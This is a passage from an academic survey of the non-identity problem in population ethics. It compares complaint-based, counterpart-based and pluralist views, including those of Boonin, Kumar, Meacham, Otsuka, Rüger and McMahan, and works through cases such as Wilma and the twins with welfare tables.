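Ben Bramble, whose view Crisp discusses, tries to explain our unease about Wilma without saying that she wrongs her child. He finds her cold. Acting coldly makes her colder, and her attitude may spread to others, so she or they are more likely to harm someone later. He concludes that the choice would not be wrong if it had no such effects on character. His explanation still relies on particular people who could object, namely the later victims. Crisp accepts that it identifies something wrong with Wilma's choice, but doubts that it is the main thing. Her doctor might say that she is being cold, but might also tell her that she could have a child with a much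 better life and that she should. In a comment on Crisp's post, Richard Chappell suggests imagining that the outcomes result from natural causes rather than anyone's choice. He thinks we have just as much reason to prefer the better outcome, although nobody's character is involved.

Algander tests Boonin's position by reversing the case. A couple can have a child now whose life will be worth not living, or wait and have a different child whose life will also be worth not living, but less bad. Almost everyone thinks that they must at least wait. Boonin's two principles do not imply this, since they specify only when an act is not wrong. If we add that creating someone with such a life harms that person, and that harming is always wrong, then the couple will act wrongly whatever they do. Algander repairs the view by allowing that acts can wrong people to different degrees. An act is wrong if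 it wrongs the people who would exist as a result more than some alternative would wrong the people who would exist if it were chosen instead. This implies that the couple must wait, but that Wilma still need not.

Algander's remaining objection is about explanation. Suppose I stay at home this weekend instead of visiting my family, who would have enjoyed it. They are slightly worse off than they would have been, so on Boonin's view I have harmed them. It seems more accurate to say that I failed to benefit them. Boonin can't treat the two descriptions as equivalent, because an act harms only people who exist if we perform it, but fails to benefit people who would exist if we did something else. If failing to benefit people who would have existed could be wrong, Wilma's choice might be wrong because of the healthy child she could have had.

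This objection counts more against the word "harm" than against the view that only complaints count. My family can complain that I could easily have done better by them, whether or not we call it harm. They exist whether or not I help them, and so do the people in any ordinary example of a wrongful failure to help. The examples therefore don't show that someone who never exists has a claim to be benefited.

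Boonin's answer is the most faithful to the view, because he rests every wrong on a particular person's loss and never appeals to the goodness of outcomes. How hard this answer is to accept depends on how many other people can complain. If Wilma's choice left her older children with less of her time, they could object. David Heyd, who also accepts that such choices are not wrong, points out that a choice that affects who will exist often also makes things worse for people whose existence doesn't depend on it. But there are no such people in the later centuries of Depletion, when everyone alive owes their existence to the policy.

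### Kumar on wronging without harming

Rahul Kumar rejects Boonin's first principle. A drunk driver who speeds past you on a narrow road wrongs you even if the car doesn't touch you, because you were entitled to more care. If we can wrong people without leaving them worse off, perhaps Wilma has wronged her child.

Kumar draws on Scanlon's idea that we should assess principles by the reasons that people in a certain position typically have, without needing to know who they will be. Anyone who depends on a parent has reason to want that parent to guard against serious, avoidable disabilities. Kumar proposes that those responsible for a dependant must not let her suffer a serious harm or disability that they could have prevented without an unreasonable burden. Parents who neglect a simple test for genetic disease violate this requirement and wrong the child they have.

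Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, reply that Kumar has not avoided the problem. Wilma could not have spared this child any suffering, because if she had taken the pills, the child would never have existed. His appeal to risk faces the same difficulty. The drunk driver could have spared you the danger by driving carefully, and you would still have existed, but Wilma could have spared her child the risk only by having a different child.

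Kumar can answer that the requirement protects whoever turns out to be Wilma's child. But the reasons that people typically have in a position can differ from those of the person who actually occupies it. For example, an infertility treatment might have unpleasant side effects for any child born as a result. People generally have reason to want to avoid such effects, but a person who could not have existed without the treatment may have no objection to it.

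On Kumar's view, Wilma's child is a real person who makes the complaint, but its content comes from comparing two possible occupants of the position of being Wilma's child. The healthy child would have done better in that position than the actual child does. This comparison is anonymous, though limited to a particular relationship and to serious disadvantages. Parfit made the same point when he compared "her child" to the general who is always on the winning side.

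### Hurley and Weinberg on respect

Hurley and Weinberg think philosophers have made the problem seem harder by considering only reasons to bring about good states of affairs. Some of these reasons depend on what is better for a particular person, and others on what is better overall. But many Kantian philosophers believe that we also have claims to respect from one another, which don't depend on either kind of outcome, and that we wrong people by violating these claims even if doing so benefits them.

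The philosopher James Woodward gave the best-known example. An airline refuses to sell someone a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. Hurley and Weinberg add the case of a surgeon who operates on a sleeping woman without her consent and improves her appearance. She may be pleased with the result and still have a serious grievance.

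Parfit had objected that a person who is glad to be alive would waive any right that stood in the way of his existence. When a surgeon amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life, we assume she would agree, and we don't think the surgeon violates her rights. By the same reasoning, we could assume that Wilma's child would waive any such right.

Hurley and Weinberg answer that real consent can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable, but that we can't infer consent from benefit. It would be wrong for me to redecorate your living room while you are out of reach in the Himalayas, even in a style you would love. Suppose we imagine offering the child a choice between a life with a disability and no life at all. They compare this to a robber's demand, "Your life with a serious disability or your life!", and agreement under such pressure would mean little.

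Hurley and Weinberg's other argument uses Parfit's own claims against him. Parfit thinks the man who wrote to *The Times* can be glad to be alive and still agree that his mother ought to have waited. Hurley and Weinberg ask why, then, his gladness should cancel the judgement that she wronged him. Parfit has no good answer if the man really has a claim against his mother. They have shown that being glad to exist need not amount to giving up a claim, but they still have to show that the man has one.

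In Hurley and Weinberg's clearest examples, we can say what would have satisfied the claim. The airline could have sold the ticket, and the surgeon could have left the woman alone. In another example, Smith has a serious disease that he could avoid passing on by waiting. He sleeps with Jones without telling her about it, and infects both her and the child she conceives. If he had taken even a few minutes to put on a condom, any child he had would have been a different one. Hurley and Weinberg argue that he wrongs the child just as he wrongs Jones, because he puts his own gratification before the claims of each. But he could have respected Jones's claim by telling her the truth or by waiting, whereas the child's only alternative to being born with the disease was not being born.

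Gregory Kavka's example of the slave child shows why such claims are appealing and why they are hard to state. A couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. Even if the child's life is worth living, it seems obvious that they wrong the child. One possible explanation is that everyone has a right not to be born into slavery. But that right would also cover a child born to loving parents who are themselves slaves with no hope of escape, and it is far from clear that those parents have done wrong.

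Hurley and Weinberg can distinguish the two couples by their motives. They do not specify a standard of care for parents, but they expect it to depend partly on whether the parents considered the child's claims and partly on whether they could easily have done better for future people. The first consideration fits a complaint by a particular person, since the child conceived for money can resent having been treated as merchandise. The second brings in an anonymous comparison, because Wilma could have done better for future people only by having a different child.

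Something similar happens when they apply Scanlon's test to the girl who has a child at fourteen. They argue that nobody could reasonably reject a principle forbidding children to become parents. Part of their reason is the burden of early motherhood on the girl herself, which is an ordinary complaint. They also note that her child could agree that she acted wrongly, because the outcome was worse overall. That is Parfit's reason, and the child's acceptance of it doesn't make it the child's own complaint.

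Their theory therefore works best when an agent shows contempt for the person created. It helps much less in a choice like Campbell's between creating Bob at 1 and Carl at 10, if the agent has nothing to gain and would care equally for either. If creating Carl is still the right choice, disrespect for Bob can't explain why. Hurley and Weinberg allow that someone who believes in claims to respect may also believe that creating Carl would be better overall, but anyone who treats this as a moral reason is a pluralist.

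### Meacham's counterparts

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham keeps the idea that a complaint requires someone to be worse off than they could have been, but changes who counts as the same person. He first measures the harm to each person in an outcome by subtracting their welfare in that outcome from the highest welfare they have in any available outcome. Unlike Scanlon, he then adds these shortfalls together across people. An option is permissible if no other option has a smaller total.

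If the girl's two possible children are different people, neither falls short of anything, and she may have a child at fourteen. Meacham avoids this result by using a version of David Lewis's theory of possibility. On Lewis's theory, Bob could have been a plumber if someone who is relevantly similar to Bob, his counterpart, is a plumber in another possible world. Lewis lets the context of a conversation determine who counts as whose counterpart. Meacham wants moral judgements to be more stable than that, so he lays down four conditions:

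1. We pair each person in one outcome with at most one person in the other, and no two people share a counterpart.
2. We pair anyone who exists before the choice with a person who is exactly alike up to that time.
3. We pair as many people as possible.
4. Among the pairings that remain, we use one that gives the outcome we are assessing the least harm.

The girl already exists, so we pair her with herself. The third condition then requires us to pair her two possible children. If the earlier child would have a life at 5 and the later child one at 10, having a child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none, so she ought to wait. Meacham thinks this explains why we say, before we have heard of the non-identity problem, that waiting would be better for her child.

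The method also helps with populations of different sizes. Suppose we can create ten people at welfare level 100 or a much larger number of other people at level 1. If nobody has a counterpart, neither option does harm, so we may create the huge population of poor lives. Meacham finds it unsatisfying that this is even permitted. If we instead pair the ten excellent lives with ten of the poor ones, each of those ten poor lives falls 99 short of its counterpart. Creating the larger population then does 990 units of harm, while creating the smaller one does none.

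But the pairing does not depend on what the children could have been. The girl's later child may share only a mother with the earlier one, and the third condition would pair strangers on different continents if that were the only way to leave fewer people unmatched. Meacham admits that someone could fairly call his view only "person-affecting-ish", but replies that it would still be interesting if it solved Parfit's problems.

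The permutation case shows how little remains of the idea of a complaint. None of i, j and k exists yet, so the second condition doesn't apply. The fourth pairs the two lives at 10 with each other, and does the same for the two lives at 5. Nobody falls short, so we may choose either outcome. It no longer matters that j would have been better off in B, because the person at 10 in B now counts as the counterpart of i.

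For the twins, Meacham's conditions pair Ann with Beth in d2, and Beth in d1 with Cathy. We might think it absurd not to pair Beth with herself. Meacham allows that further conditions might improve the fit with our ordinary judgements about identity, so we can try adding a condition that requires pairing Beth with herself.

| | Harm in d1 | Harm in d2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meacham's conditions | 0 | 1 |
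| With Beth paired with herself | 20 | 21 |

With either pairing, we ought to choose d1. Pairing Beth with herself counts her lost years in full, but it also makes Cathy the counterpart of Ann, so Cathy falls short by 21. As with Bader's matchings, the difference in harm equals the difference between the totals whenever we choose between two outcomes with the same number of future people. In those choices Meacham ranks the outcomes as a utilitarian would, so he is counting anonymous goodness, though he calls it harm. When the number of future people differs, his view departs from utilitarianism, but it still doesn't matter which future people have which lives.

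We could not defend d2 by comparing complaints one at a time, as Scanlon does, since 21 is more than 20. Appealing to Kumar's positions would not help either, if being Beth's twin is one of them. Whatever allows Wilma's child to complain about not being someone healthier will also allow Cathy to complain about not being Ann. So those who want Beth's complaint to determine the choice for the twins can't use this kind of comparison to explain what Wilma did wrong.

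## Views on which both reasons count

We may think both that Wilma should have taken the pills and that we should choose d2 for the twins. Pluralists can accept both judgements, explaining the first by the goodness of the outcomes and the second by Beth's complaint.

Rüger argues for pluralism from two cases. He thinks we ought to choose B in the permutation case, and goodness can't explain that judgement because the two outcomes are equally good. He also thinks we ought to choose A in the non-identity case, where nobody has a complaint, so complaints can't explain that judgement. Someone who accepts both judgements therefore needs both reasons.

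Some of these judgements are more secure than others. Most philosophers agree that we ought to choose the better outcome in non-identity cases, though Boonin denies it. But Parfit would deny that j's complaint matters. The permutation case also has the same structure as the choice between the medical programmes, which many people consider equally worthwhile. Anyone who prefers B but has no preference between the programmes must find a relevant difference between the two cases or give up one of these judgements.

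Otsuka (2017), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, defends Beth's complaint by building up the twins case from two simpler choices. In the first, you will adopt only one child, Beth, who will live to 50 or to 70, and the longer life would burden nobody. You clearly ought to give her the longer life. In the second, you can create Ann, who would live to 71, or create nobody. Otsuka thinks you may create nobody. If we combine these choices, you can either create Ann and leave Beth to die at 50, or create nobody and let Beth live to 70. You have a strong reason to help Beth and no duty to create Ann, so Otsuka concludes that you ought to help Beth, even though the total is 121 years with Ann and 70 without her. If we then add Cathy to the option in which you help Beth, we have the twins case, where helping Beth reduces total welfare by far less.

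A pluralist also has to say how much goodness a complaint can outweigh. The outcomes in the permutation case are equally good, so we ought to choose B even if the reason to avoid complaints is very weak. Rüger imagines raising i's level in A from 10 to 10 + e. If complaints do more than break ties, we still ought to choose B for some positive value of e. But there must also be a larger value for which we ought to choose A. Otherwise, goodness would count only when nobody had a complaint.

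Parfit calls this kind of pluralism Temkin's View, after the philosopher Larry Temkin. On this view, what we ought to choose depends partly on how good the outcomes are and partly on whether anyone would have a complaint. Otsuka reports that Temkin is generally neutral about creating people. But Temkin thinks that if we are going to create a particular person, we must try to make that person as well off as possible, just as we must for people who already exist. Otsuka agrees with Temkin that we needn't create people merely because their lives would be good, but gives less weight to the complaints of people we needn't have created. Rüger gives these complaints full weight, but thinks we sometimes ought to create people because their lives would be good.

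### Better outcomes or wrong choices

We could give special importance to Beth's twenty years without appealing to complaints. Perhaps a benefit to someone who will exist anyway adds more to the goodness of an outcome than an equal benefit to someone who might never have existed. McMahan (2012) explores this suggestion, which Parfit calls the Two-Tier View, in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*.

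McMahan asks us to compare three options when we can choose only one. We could create someone who will live to 80 instead of someone else who would live to 60. We could enable a future person, who will be born whatever we do, to live to 80 rather than 60. Or we could do the same for someone alive now.

Creating the longer-lived person and helping the future person seem equally good, since this is the choice between the medical programmes on a smaller scale. Helping the future person and helping the living person also seem equally good, because distance in time seems to matter no more than distance in space. But helping the living person seems better than creating a longer-lived one. That was McMahan's first reaction, and he suspects that many people share it. These three judgements can't all be true. McMahan finds it very implausible that the living person matters more than the future person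 merely because the living person already exists. So if helping the living person is better than creating the longer-lived one, helping the future person must also be better than creating the longer-lived one, and the No-Difference View is false.

McMahan supports this conclusion by considering what the people affected could later think. Suppose we create the longer-lived person, so the future person dies at 60. The future person can correctly think that we could have given them twenty more years without making anyone worse off. McMahan calls this "a bitter thought". If we help the future person instead, nobody can have such a thought. Someone we create still dies at 60, but would otherwise never have existed.

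McMahan suggests discounting a benefit to a person we create only when the alternative is that this person never exists. To see why, suppose we can create a child who will live to 80, create the same child with a life of only 60 years, or create nobody. The extra 20 years seem to matter as much for this child as for anyone else, because the child would be worse off with the shorter life.

To illustrate the suggestion with a simplified calculation, suppose that welfare counts a fraction w as much for someone who exists in only one of two outcomes as for someone who exists in both.

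| | Value of each outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation case | A: 5 + 10w; B: 10 + 5w | B is better if w is below 1 |
| Non-identity case | A: 5 + 10w; B: 5 + w | A is better if w is above 0 |
| Twins case | d1: 50 + 71w; d2: 70 + 50w | d2 is better if w is below 20/21, or about 0.95 |

McMahan gives no exact value for w, but any moderate discount would produce the pluralist's answer in all three cases. So we might not need two kinds of reason if the goodness of an outcome can depend on who would exist in the alternative.

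Rüger denies that it can. He adds a third outcome to the permutation case, following an argument of Parfit's:

| | i | j | k | Complaint when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | Ω | j, 5 |
| B | Ω | 10 | 5 | k, 5 |
| C | 5 | Ω | 10 | i, 5 |

If we compare these outcomes in pairs and discount benefits as McMahan suggests, B is better than A because j exists in both and gains 5. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because k gains 5, and A is better than C because i gains 5. Each outcome is then worse than one of the others, so none is best. Rüger thinks it obvious that the three are equally good when all are available, since each contains one life at 10 and one at 5.

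Someone who wants to keep McMahan's suggestion could say that B is better than A when these are the only options, but that the two are equally good when we can also choose C. Temkin defends a general view of this kind, on which the goodness of an outcome can depend on the outcomes we compare it with. Rüger finds this hard to believe. Adding C changes nobody's welfare in A or B, and he thinks the goodness of an outcome depends only on what it contains.

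Complaints, by contrast, should depend on which options we have, because they concern what else we could have done for someone. When we can choose only A or B, j has a complaint against A and nobody has one against B. When we can also choose C, k has a complaint against B, because k would be at 5 and could have been at 10. There is now one complaint of size 5 against each outcome, so we may choose any of them. Rüger can therefore say that A and B are equally good in both situations, but that it is wrong to choose A when B is the only alternative.

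This argument won't persuade someone who already accepts Temkin's view of goodness. In choices between two outcomes, it may also make little practical difference whether we call A worse or wrong to choose. The difference is clearer when natural causes, rather than anyone's choice, will produce either A or B. McMahan's suggestion then gives an onlooker a reason to hope for B. On Rüger's view the onlooker has no such reason, because the outcomes are equally good and j would have nobody to complain about.

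Chappell (2022), in *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives*, also combines two kinds of reason. He thinks we have a much stronger reason to pay for bednets that save a young child from malaria than to pay for fertility treatment that leads to an additional birth. In his view, we have an impersonal reason to do either, because each adds a good life or extends one, and a further reason to save the living child for that child's own sake. Once the additional child exists, we may have as much reason to be glad that this child was created as that the other was saved. Before we choose, however, our reason to create a child is weaker. In reply to a reader, Chappell tentatively suggests that it might be half as strong, though he could easily accept any figure from 0.2 to 0.8. Any figure in that range would favour d2 for the twins if we used it for w in the calculation above.

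Like Rüger, Chappell thinks we can have a special reason to help someone even if this makes no difference to the impersonal value of the world. But he thinks we have this reason only toward people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. Otsuka uses the same distinction to separate strong complaints from weak ones.

### Complaints that depend on our choice

If every complaint had as much weight as Beth's, pluralists might have to accept worse outcomes merely to prevent anyone from having a complaint. Otsuka considers a choice with an additional pair of twins:

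| | Ann | Beth | Cathy | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 71 | 50 | Ω | Ω |
| d2 | Ω | 70 | 50 | Ω |
| d3 | Ω | Ω | 69 | 50 |

Beth has a complaint of 20 against d1, and Cathy has a complaint of 19 against d2. Nobody has a complaint against d3, although it is the worst of the three. Otsuka thinks that we should still choose d1. Choosing d3 would do nothing for Beth, since she would never exist. Only d2 would give her the years she lacks in d1, and Cathy would then have a complaint almost as large as Beth's complaint against d1.

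To explain why Beth's complaint is decisive in the original case but not in this one, Otsuka proposes that we proceed as follows:

1. Set aside any option that it would be manifestly unreasonable to choose.
2. Ask who will exist whichever of the remaining options we choose.
3. Give great weight to these people's complaints, which can often justify choosing a worse outcome.
4. Give much less weight to everyone else's complaints, which can almost never justify doing so.

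In the original twins case, Beth is choice-independent, so we ought to choose d2. In the case with Dana, all four children are choice-dependent, so we ought to choose the best outcome, d1. Otsuka at first says that the complaints of choice-dependent people can never justify choosing a worse outcome. He later adds "almost", because it is hard to believe that a very large complaint could not justify even a tiny loss of goodness.

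Otsuka thinks that choice-dependent people can have complaints. He compares two choices, each with the further option of creating nobody. In the first, we can create Beth with a life of either 50 or 70 years. In the second, we can create either Beth with a life of 50 years or Ann with a life of 70. We have a reason to prefer the longer life in both choices, but Otsuka thinks it is stronger when both lives would be Beth's. The lifespans are the same in both choices, so anonymous goodness can't explain the difference. It must come from the complaint Beth would have if we gave her only 50 years when we could have given her 70.

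Otsuka explains the difference in weight by claiming that any complaint you have against an option is weaker if we could reasonably have chosen something even worse for you.

Otsuka's example is a new airport, which officials could build either southwest or southeast of a large city. Villages near the chosen site will suffer severe harm, and villages near the other site will suffer moderate harm. Villages due south of the city, between the two sites, will suffer moderate harm either way. Suppose the officials choose the southwestern site. The southerners and the southeasterners then suffer equally, and both would have been better off with no airport. But Otsuka thinks the southeasterners have the weaker complaint, because the officials had equally good reasons to build the airport next to them, and so they were lucky to suffer only moderate harm. The southerners were not lucky in this way,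 since they would have suffered moderate harm whichever site was chosen.

Otsuka applies this to the twins by adding an option, d3, in which none of the three children ever exists:

| | Ann | Beth | Cathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 71 | 50 | Ω |
| d2 | Ω | 70 | 50 |
| d3 | Ω | Ω | Ω |

Otsuka assumes that we may choose d3, because we are not obliged to create people whose lives would be good. If we choose d1 instead, Beth gets fifty good years she would not have had in d3. He thinks this weakens her case for a "second helping" of twenty more years.

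The three children are now in the same position, since for each of them we could reasonably have chosen an option in which that child never existed. If we measure what we give each child against never existing, Ann receives 71 years in d1, while Beth receives 50 years in d1 and 70 in d2. But these are the lengths of their lives, which we have already counted in judging how good the outcomes are. Otsuka sees no reason to count them again by giving Beth's complaint enough weight to justify choosing a worse outcome. He concludes that we may choose d1 or d3, but not d2.

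Otsuka thinks we must choose d2 if d3, having no children, is unavailable, but that d2 becomes wrong if d3 is available, even if we don't want to remain childless. This seems to violate contraction consistency, although Otsuka denies that d1 is the same option once Beth's complaint against it has changed. Even setting aside general principles of choice, it is hard to see why parents who have decided to have the twins should owe Beth less because they could have had no children.

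### Complaints of full strength

Rüger avoids this result by giving the same weight to the complaints of choice-dependent and choice-independent people. He rejects comparativism, so he denies that d1 is better for Beth than d3. On his view, her complaint depends only on the fact that she would be at 50 and could have been at 70.

In place of Otsuka's distinction, Rüger distinguishes between people who have only one possible welfare level and people who have several. This table shows how the two distinctions differ:

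| | i | j | k | l | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | j, 5; l, 5 |
| B | Ω | 10 | 5 | 10 | none |
| C | Ω | Ω | 5 | 10 | none |

Whenever i or k exists, they are at 5, so neither can have a complaint as long as we consider only lives worth living. This is true even though k will exist whatever we choose. But j and l could each be at 5 or at 10, so each has a complaint of 5 if we choose A. Otsuka would give great weight to l's complaint, because l exists in all three outcomes, and much less to j's, because j does not exist in C. Rüger gives both complaints the same weight.

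When we add the childless option to the twins case, Ann and Cathy still have only one possible level each, and Beth still has two, so Beth's complaint against d1 is as strong as before. Rüger would rule out d3, because he thinks good lives are a reason to create people and nobody has a complaint against d2. Between d1 and d2, we ought to choose d2 if Beth's complaint outweighs the loss of one year in the total.

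Otsuka and Rüger's disagreement about Beth is separate from their disagreement about the childless option. We could agree with Rüger that adding d3 does not weaken Beth's complaint, and with Otsuka that we have no duty to create anyone. On this view, we may choose d2 or d3, but not d1. We needn't have children, but if we have the twins, we should let Beth live to 70. This may be the most natural verdict for someone who holds the ordinary view that having children is optional.

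### Which options are reasonable

Otsuka's proposal depends on excluding unreasonable options before we ask whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose we add to the original twins case an option of creating Dana, who would live to 30, and Eve, who would live to 20, instead of any of the other children. Beth would not exist in this option, so if we counted it, her existence would depend on our choice. But it would be absurd to justify giving Beth only 50 years of life by telling her that we might have created Dana and Eve, or that we might have had her enslaved and tortured. Otsuka says that neither of these is a "genuine moral option", meaning one that we could reasonably consider when deciding what to do. An option can meet this standard and still turn out to be wrong. The childless option is genuine, in his view, because we have no duty to create people.

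Rüger objects that Otsuka does not define a genuine option clearly enough. When we decide which options are genuine, we also decide whose existence depends on our choice, and so whose complaints have great weight. Parents who want to choose d1 would have a reason to insist that remaining childless is a reasonable option for them, since this would weaken Beth's complaint.

Otsuka considers a related difficulty. A manifestly unreasonable option can become reasonable as the people in it become better off. If this happened at a precise point, a tiny improvement in one option could change which of the other options we ought to choose. Otsuka replies that there is no precise point. Between the clearly genuine options and the clearly non-genuine ones, there is a range in which it is indeterminate whether an option is genuine, and a tiny improvement can't move an option from one side of this range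 to the other. This avoids the sudden change, but when an option falls within the range, his proposal does not settle how much weight a complaint has.

Rüger also thinks Otsuka's distinction leads to a strange ranking of options. Suppose we must either create Dana and Eve or create nobody. Dana and Eve's lives would be worth living and nobody else would be affected, so Rüger thinks we ought to create them. But if we could also create the twins, Otsuka would count creating nobody as a genuine option and would not count creating Dana and Eve as one. He would therefore exclude an option that is better than one he includes.

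This objection has less force against someone who agrees with Otsuka that we have no duty to create people. Otsuka could say that parents don't need to justify remaining childless, but do need to justify having children who will live to 30 and 20 when they could have had children who would live to 70 and 50. That explains why he treats the options differently in this example. But his account of how strong a complaint is still depends on a general test of which options are reasonable, which this explanation doesn't yet provide.

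### Can a worse alternative weaken a complaint?

Harney and Khawaja (2022), in *How to Assess Claims in Multiple-Option Choice Sets*, criticise the claim that Otsuka illustrates with the airport. They call it the Weakening View, and they test it in a choice where everyone will exist whatever we do:

| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 70 | 50 |
| d2 | 50 | 70 |
| d3 | 50 | 45 |

We have to assume that the interests of other people make d3 a reasonable option. Ann has a complaint of 20 against d2, and Beth has a complaint of 20 against d1. But Beth would be even worse off in d3 than in d1, so on the Weakening View her complaint is weaker than Ann's, and we have more reason to choose d1.

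Harney and Khawaja reply that if Beth's gain in d1 compared with d3 matters, her gain in d2 compared with d3 should matter too. Beth would gain 25 in d2 compared with d3, while Ann would gain only 20 in d1 compared with d3. If people have claims to such gains, Beth's claim to d2 is stronger than Ann's claim to d1, and this may cancel the effect of weakening Beth's complaint. Otsuka therefore has to hold that a gain can weaken a complaint but never gives anyone a claim to an option. Harney and Khawaja see no reason for this restriction.

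Otsuka could answer that complaints are objections, and that one way to answer an objection is to point to a worse alternative. Telling the southeasterners that they were lucky gives them a reason to protest less, not a further claim to anything. This makes the restriction easier to understand, but someone who thinks people have claims to benefits as well as complaints about losses will still find it arbitrary.

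Another of their examples concerns how far a complaint can weaken. Suppose Ann could be at 70, 50 or 1, and nobody else has a complaint whichever option we choose. At 50, she is 20 below her best level and 49 above her worst. If we subtracted her gain from her loss, she would have no complaint about being at 50, even though we could have put her at 70 without giving anyone else a complaint.

Otsuka doesn't say how to calculate the weakening, so he could limit it so that some of Ann's complaint always remains. He could also exclude the option in which she is at 1 as unreasonable, but Harney and Khawaja point out that adding other people to their examples can make every option reasonable. They also think that it would be a mistake to reduce Ann's complaint greatly, even if some of it remains, and they explain why with an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. If a woman is smiling, we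 have a reason to think that she is happy. If we learn that her mother has just died, we have a stronger reason to think that she is unhappy, but her smile is still a reason to think that she is happy. If we learn that she is only acting, her smile is no longer a reason to think so. Harney and Khawaja think that Ann's possible fall to 1 is like the mother's death. It may give us a reason to leave Ann at 50, but it doesn't make the loss of 20 matter any less.

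The Weakening View faces a further difficulty when the worse alternative is never existing. The southeasterners would have suffered from living next to the airport, but Beth would not have suffered in d3, because she would never have existed. Her fifty years in d1 are a gain compared with d3 only if comparativism is true. Otsuka accepts a version of comparativism from Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, on which existing can be better for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On this version, the comparison holds only if Beth exists. Harney and Khawaja object that we would then have to know which option we were going to choose before we could tell how strong her complaint was.

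That objection may not be decisive. To assess any complaint against d1, we suppose that we choose d1 and ask what the people in it could say. Beth would then exist, so we can also ask whether she would have gained compared with d3. The more serious doubt is whether existing can be better for her than never existing.

Otsuka also could not avoid comparativism by using Parfit's idea that a life can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Beth's fifty years are good for her whether or not we could have remained childless. If their being good for her weakened her complaint, it would also do so in the original twins case. To explain why adding d3 makes a difference, Otsuka needs to compare d1 with d3.

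Harney and Khawaja also doubt that we should divide people by whether their existence depends on our choice. They describe a choice with 101 options. In d1, Ann is at 70 and Beth is at 50, and in d2 their levels are reversed. In each of the next 98 options, Beth is at 50 and someone other than Ann is at 70. In the last option, nobody exists. Ann exists in two of the options and Beth exists in a hundred, but both are choice-dependent, so Otsuka would greatly reduce the weight of both their complaints. Harney and Khawaja think we have much more reason to benefit Beth than Ann, because there is only one option in which Beth does not exist.

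Their own theory avoids this result by combining each person's gains and losses across all the options. Rüger's does not, because he would treat the two complaints as equally strong, though he would give both full weight. So anyone who shares this judgement about Beth has reason to doubt both his account and Otsuka's.

Harney and Khawaja, however, side with Rüger about the twins. They find it incredible that adding an option in which nobody exists could weaken Beth's complaint against d1. If they are right, the fact that we could have had no children does not make it permissible to choose d1. But this does not imply that we ought to choose d2, because nobody has a complaint against d3 either. Whether we may choose d3 depends on whether the good lives Beth and Cathy would have are a reason to create them.

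## Whether a good life is a reason to create someone

If a couple choose to remain childless instead of having Beth and Cathy, they wrong nobody, but the world then lacks 120 years of good life. Does that count against their choice? Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives a simpler example without the burdens of raising children. Eve will exist only if you press a button. If you do, she will have sixty happy years without any suffering, and nobody else will gain or lose.

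You have no reason to press the button if only complaints count, because Eve can't object to never existing. If only goodness counts, you ought to press it as long as her life would make the outcome better. Pluralists think that goodness gives reasons, so they can deny that you have a reason to create Eve only if they deny that her life would improve the outcome. This is why Rüger objects when Otsuka assumes, without argument, that we have no duty to create people whose lives would be good.

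Otsuka's assumption is common. The neutrality intuition is that adding a person with a good life is in itself neither better nor required. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, quotes Jan Narveson's classic statement of it: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The philosopher John Broome, who rejects the intuition but still finds it attractive, points out that it deeply affects how we think about public safety. When a safer road saves lives, the people saved will have descendants, whose combined welfare will usually be far greater than their own. We ignore the descendants' welfare when we decide what the road is worth.

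An example from Thomas illustrates how drastic the intuition's implications can be. Suppose the Earth will be vaporised next year, killing everyone painlessly, unless we prevent it. If we do, a thousand more generations will live, mostly with good lives, but everyone alive now will endure a period of suffering that is slightly worse for them than a painless death. On one natural reading of Narveson's slogan, we should let the Earth be destroyed. But if additional good lives make the world better, we should almost certainly endure the suffering.

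Rüger distinguishes the claim that adding a happy person doesn't in itself make an outcome better from the claim that a person's future happiness doesn't in itself give us a reason to create them. He suspects that many people accept the first claim because they confuse it with the ordinary belief that nobody is obliged to have children. Because real births always affect other people, he suggests imagining that we could press a button to make happy people appear in a distant galaxy. The first claim seems to him much less plausible in that case. Pummer considers almost the same example and still thinks we would be under no pressure to create them, so intuitions about the example won't settle the dispute.

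### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

If comparativism is true, Eve's life might improve the outcome by being better for her than never existing. This matters especially to anyone who thinks an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. In *The Value of Existence*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) describe a choice between two futures. The people alive now will fare equally well in both. In one, all later people will have excellent lives. In the other, the same number of different people will have hellish lives. If comparativism is false, neither future is better for anyone, so on that view neither is better. That is very hard to believe, so we must either accept comparativism or allow that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone.

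Narveson thought that comparativism made no sense. We can ask whether a child is happy, but not whether the child is happier as a result of being born. The child was not less happy before birth, and there is no unborn double to compare the child with. Broome's argument against comparativism is more precise:

1. Suppose that living is better for a person than never living at all.
2. Then if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
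3. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for.
4. So living can't be better for her than never living at all.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the step from 1 to 2. They treat "better for" as a relation between three things: a state in which a person has a certain life, a state in which she never exists, and the person herself. The two states are abstract possibilities, which exist whether or not they come about, but the person exists only if she is alive. If Eve exists, all three exist, so her life can be better for her than never existing, in which case never existing *is* worse for her. But it doesn't follow that never existing *would have been* worse for her, because Eve herself would then have been missing from the relation.

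When one outcome is better for someone, we normally infer without noticing that the other would have been worse for them. If treatment is better for Ruth's child, then going without it would be worse for that child. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain this inference as a habit we form by comparing outcomes in which the same person exists. The inference is safe in those cases, but they see no reason to extend it to cases in which the person might not exist.

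Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also deny that something can be better for a person only if it gives her a higher level of welfare. They suggest that we can decide what is better for Eve by imagining a guardian angel who cares only about her. The angel would prefer Eve's having a good life to her never existing, and her never existing to her having a miserable life. We can make sense of these preferences without supposing, as Melinda Roberts does, that a person who never exists has a welfare level of zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that she has no welfare level.

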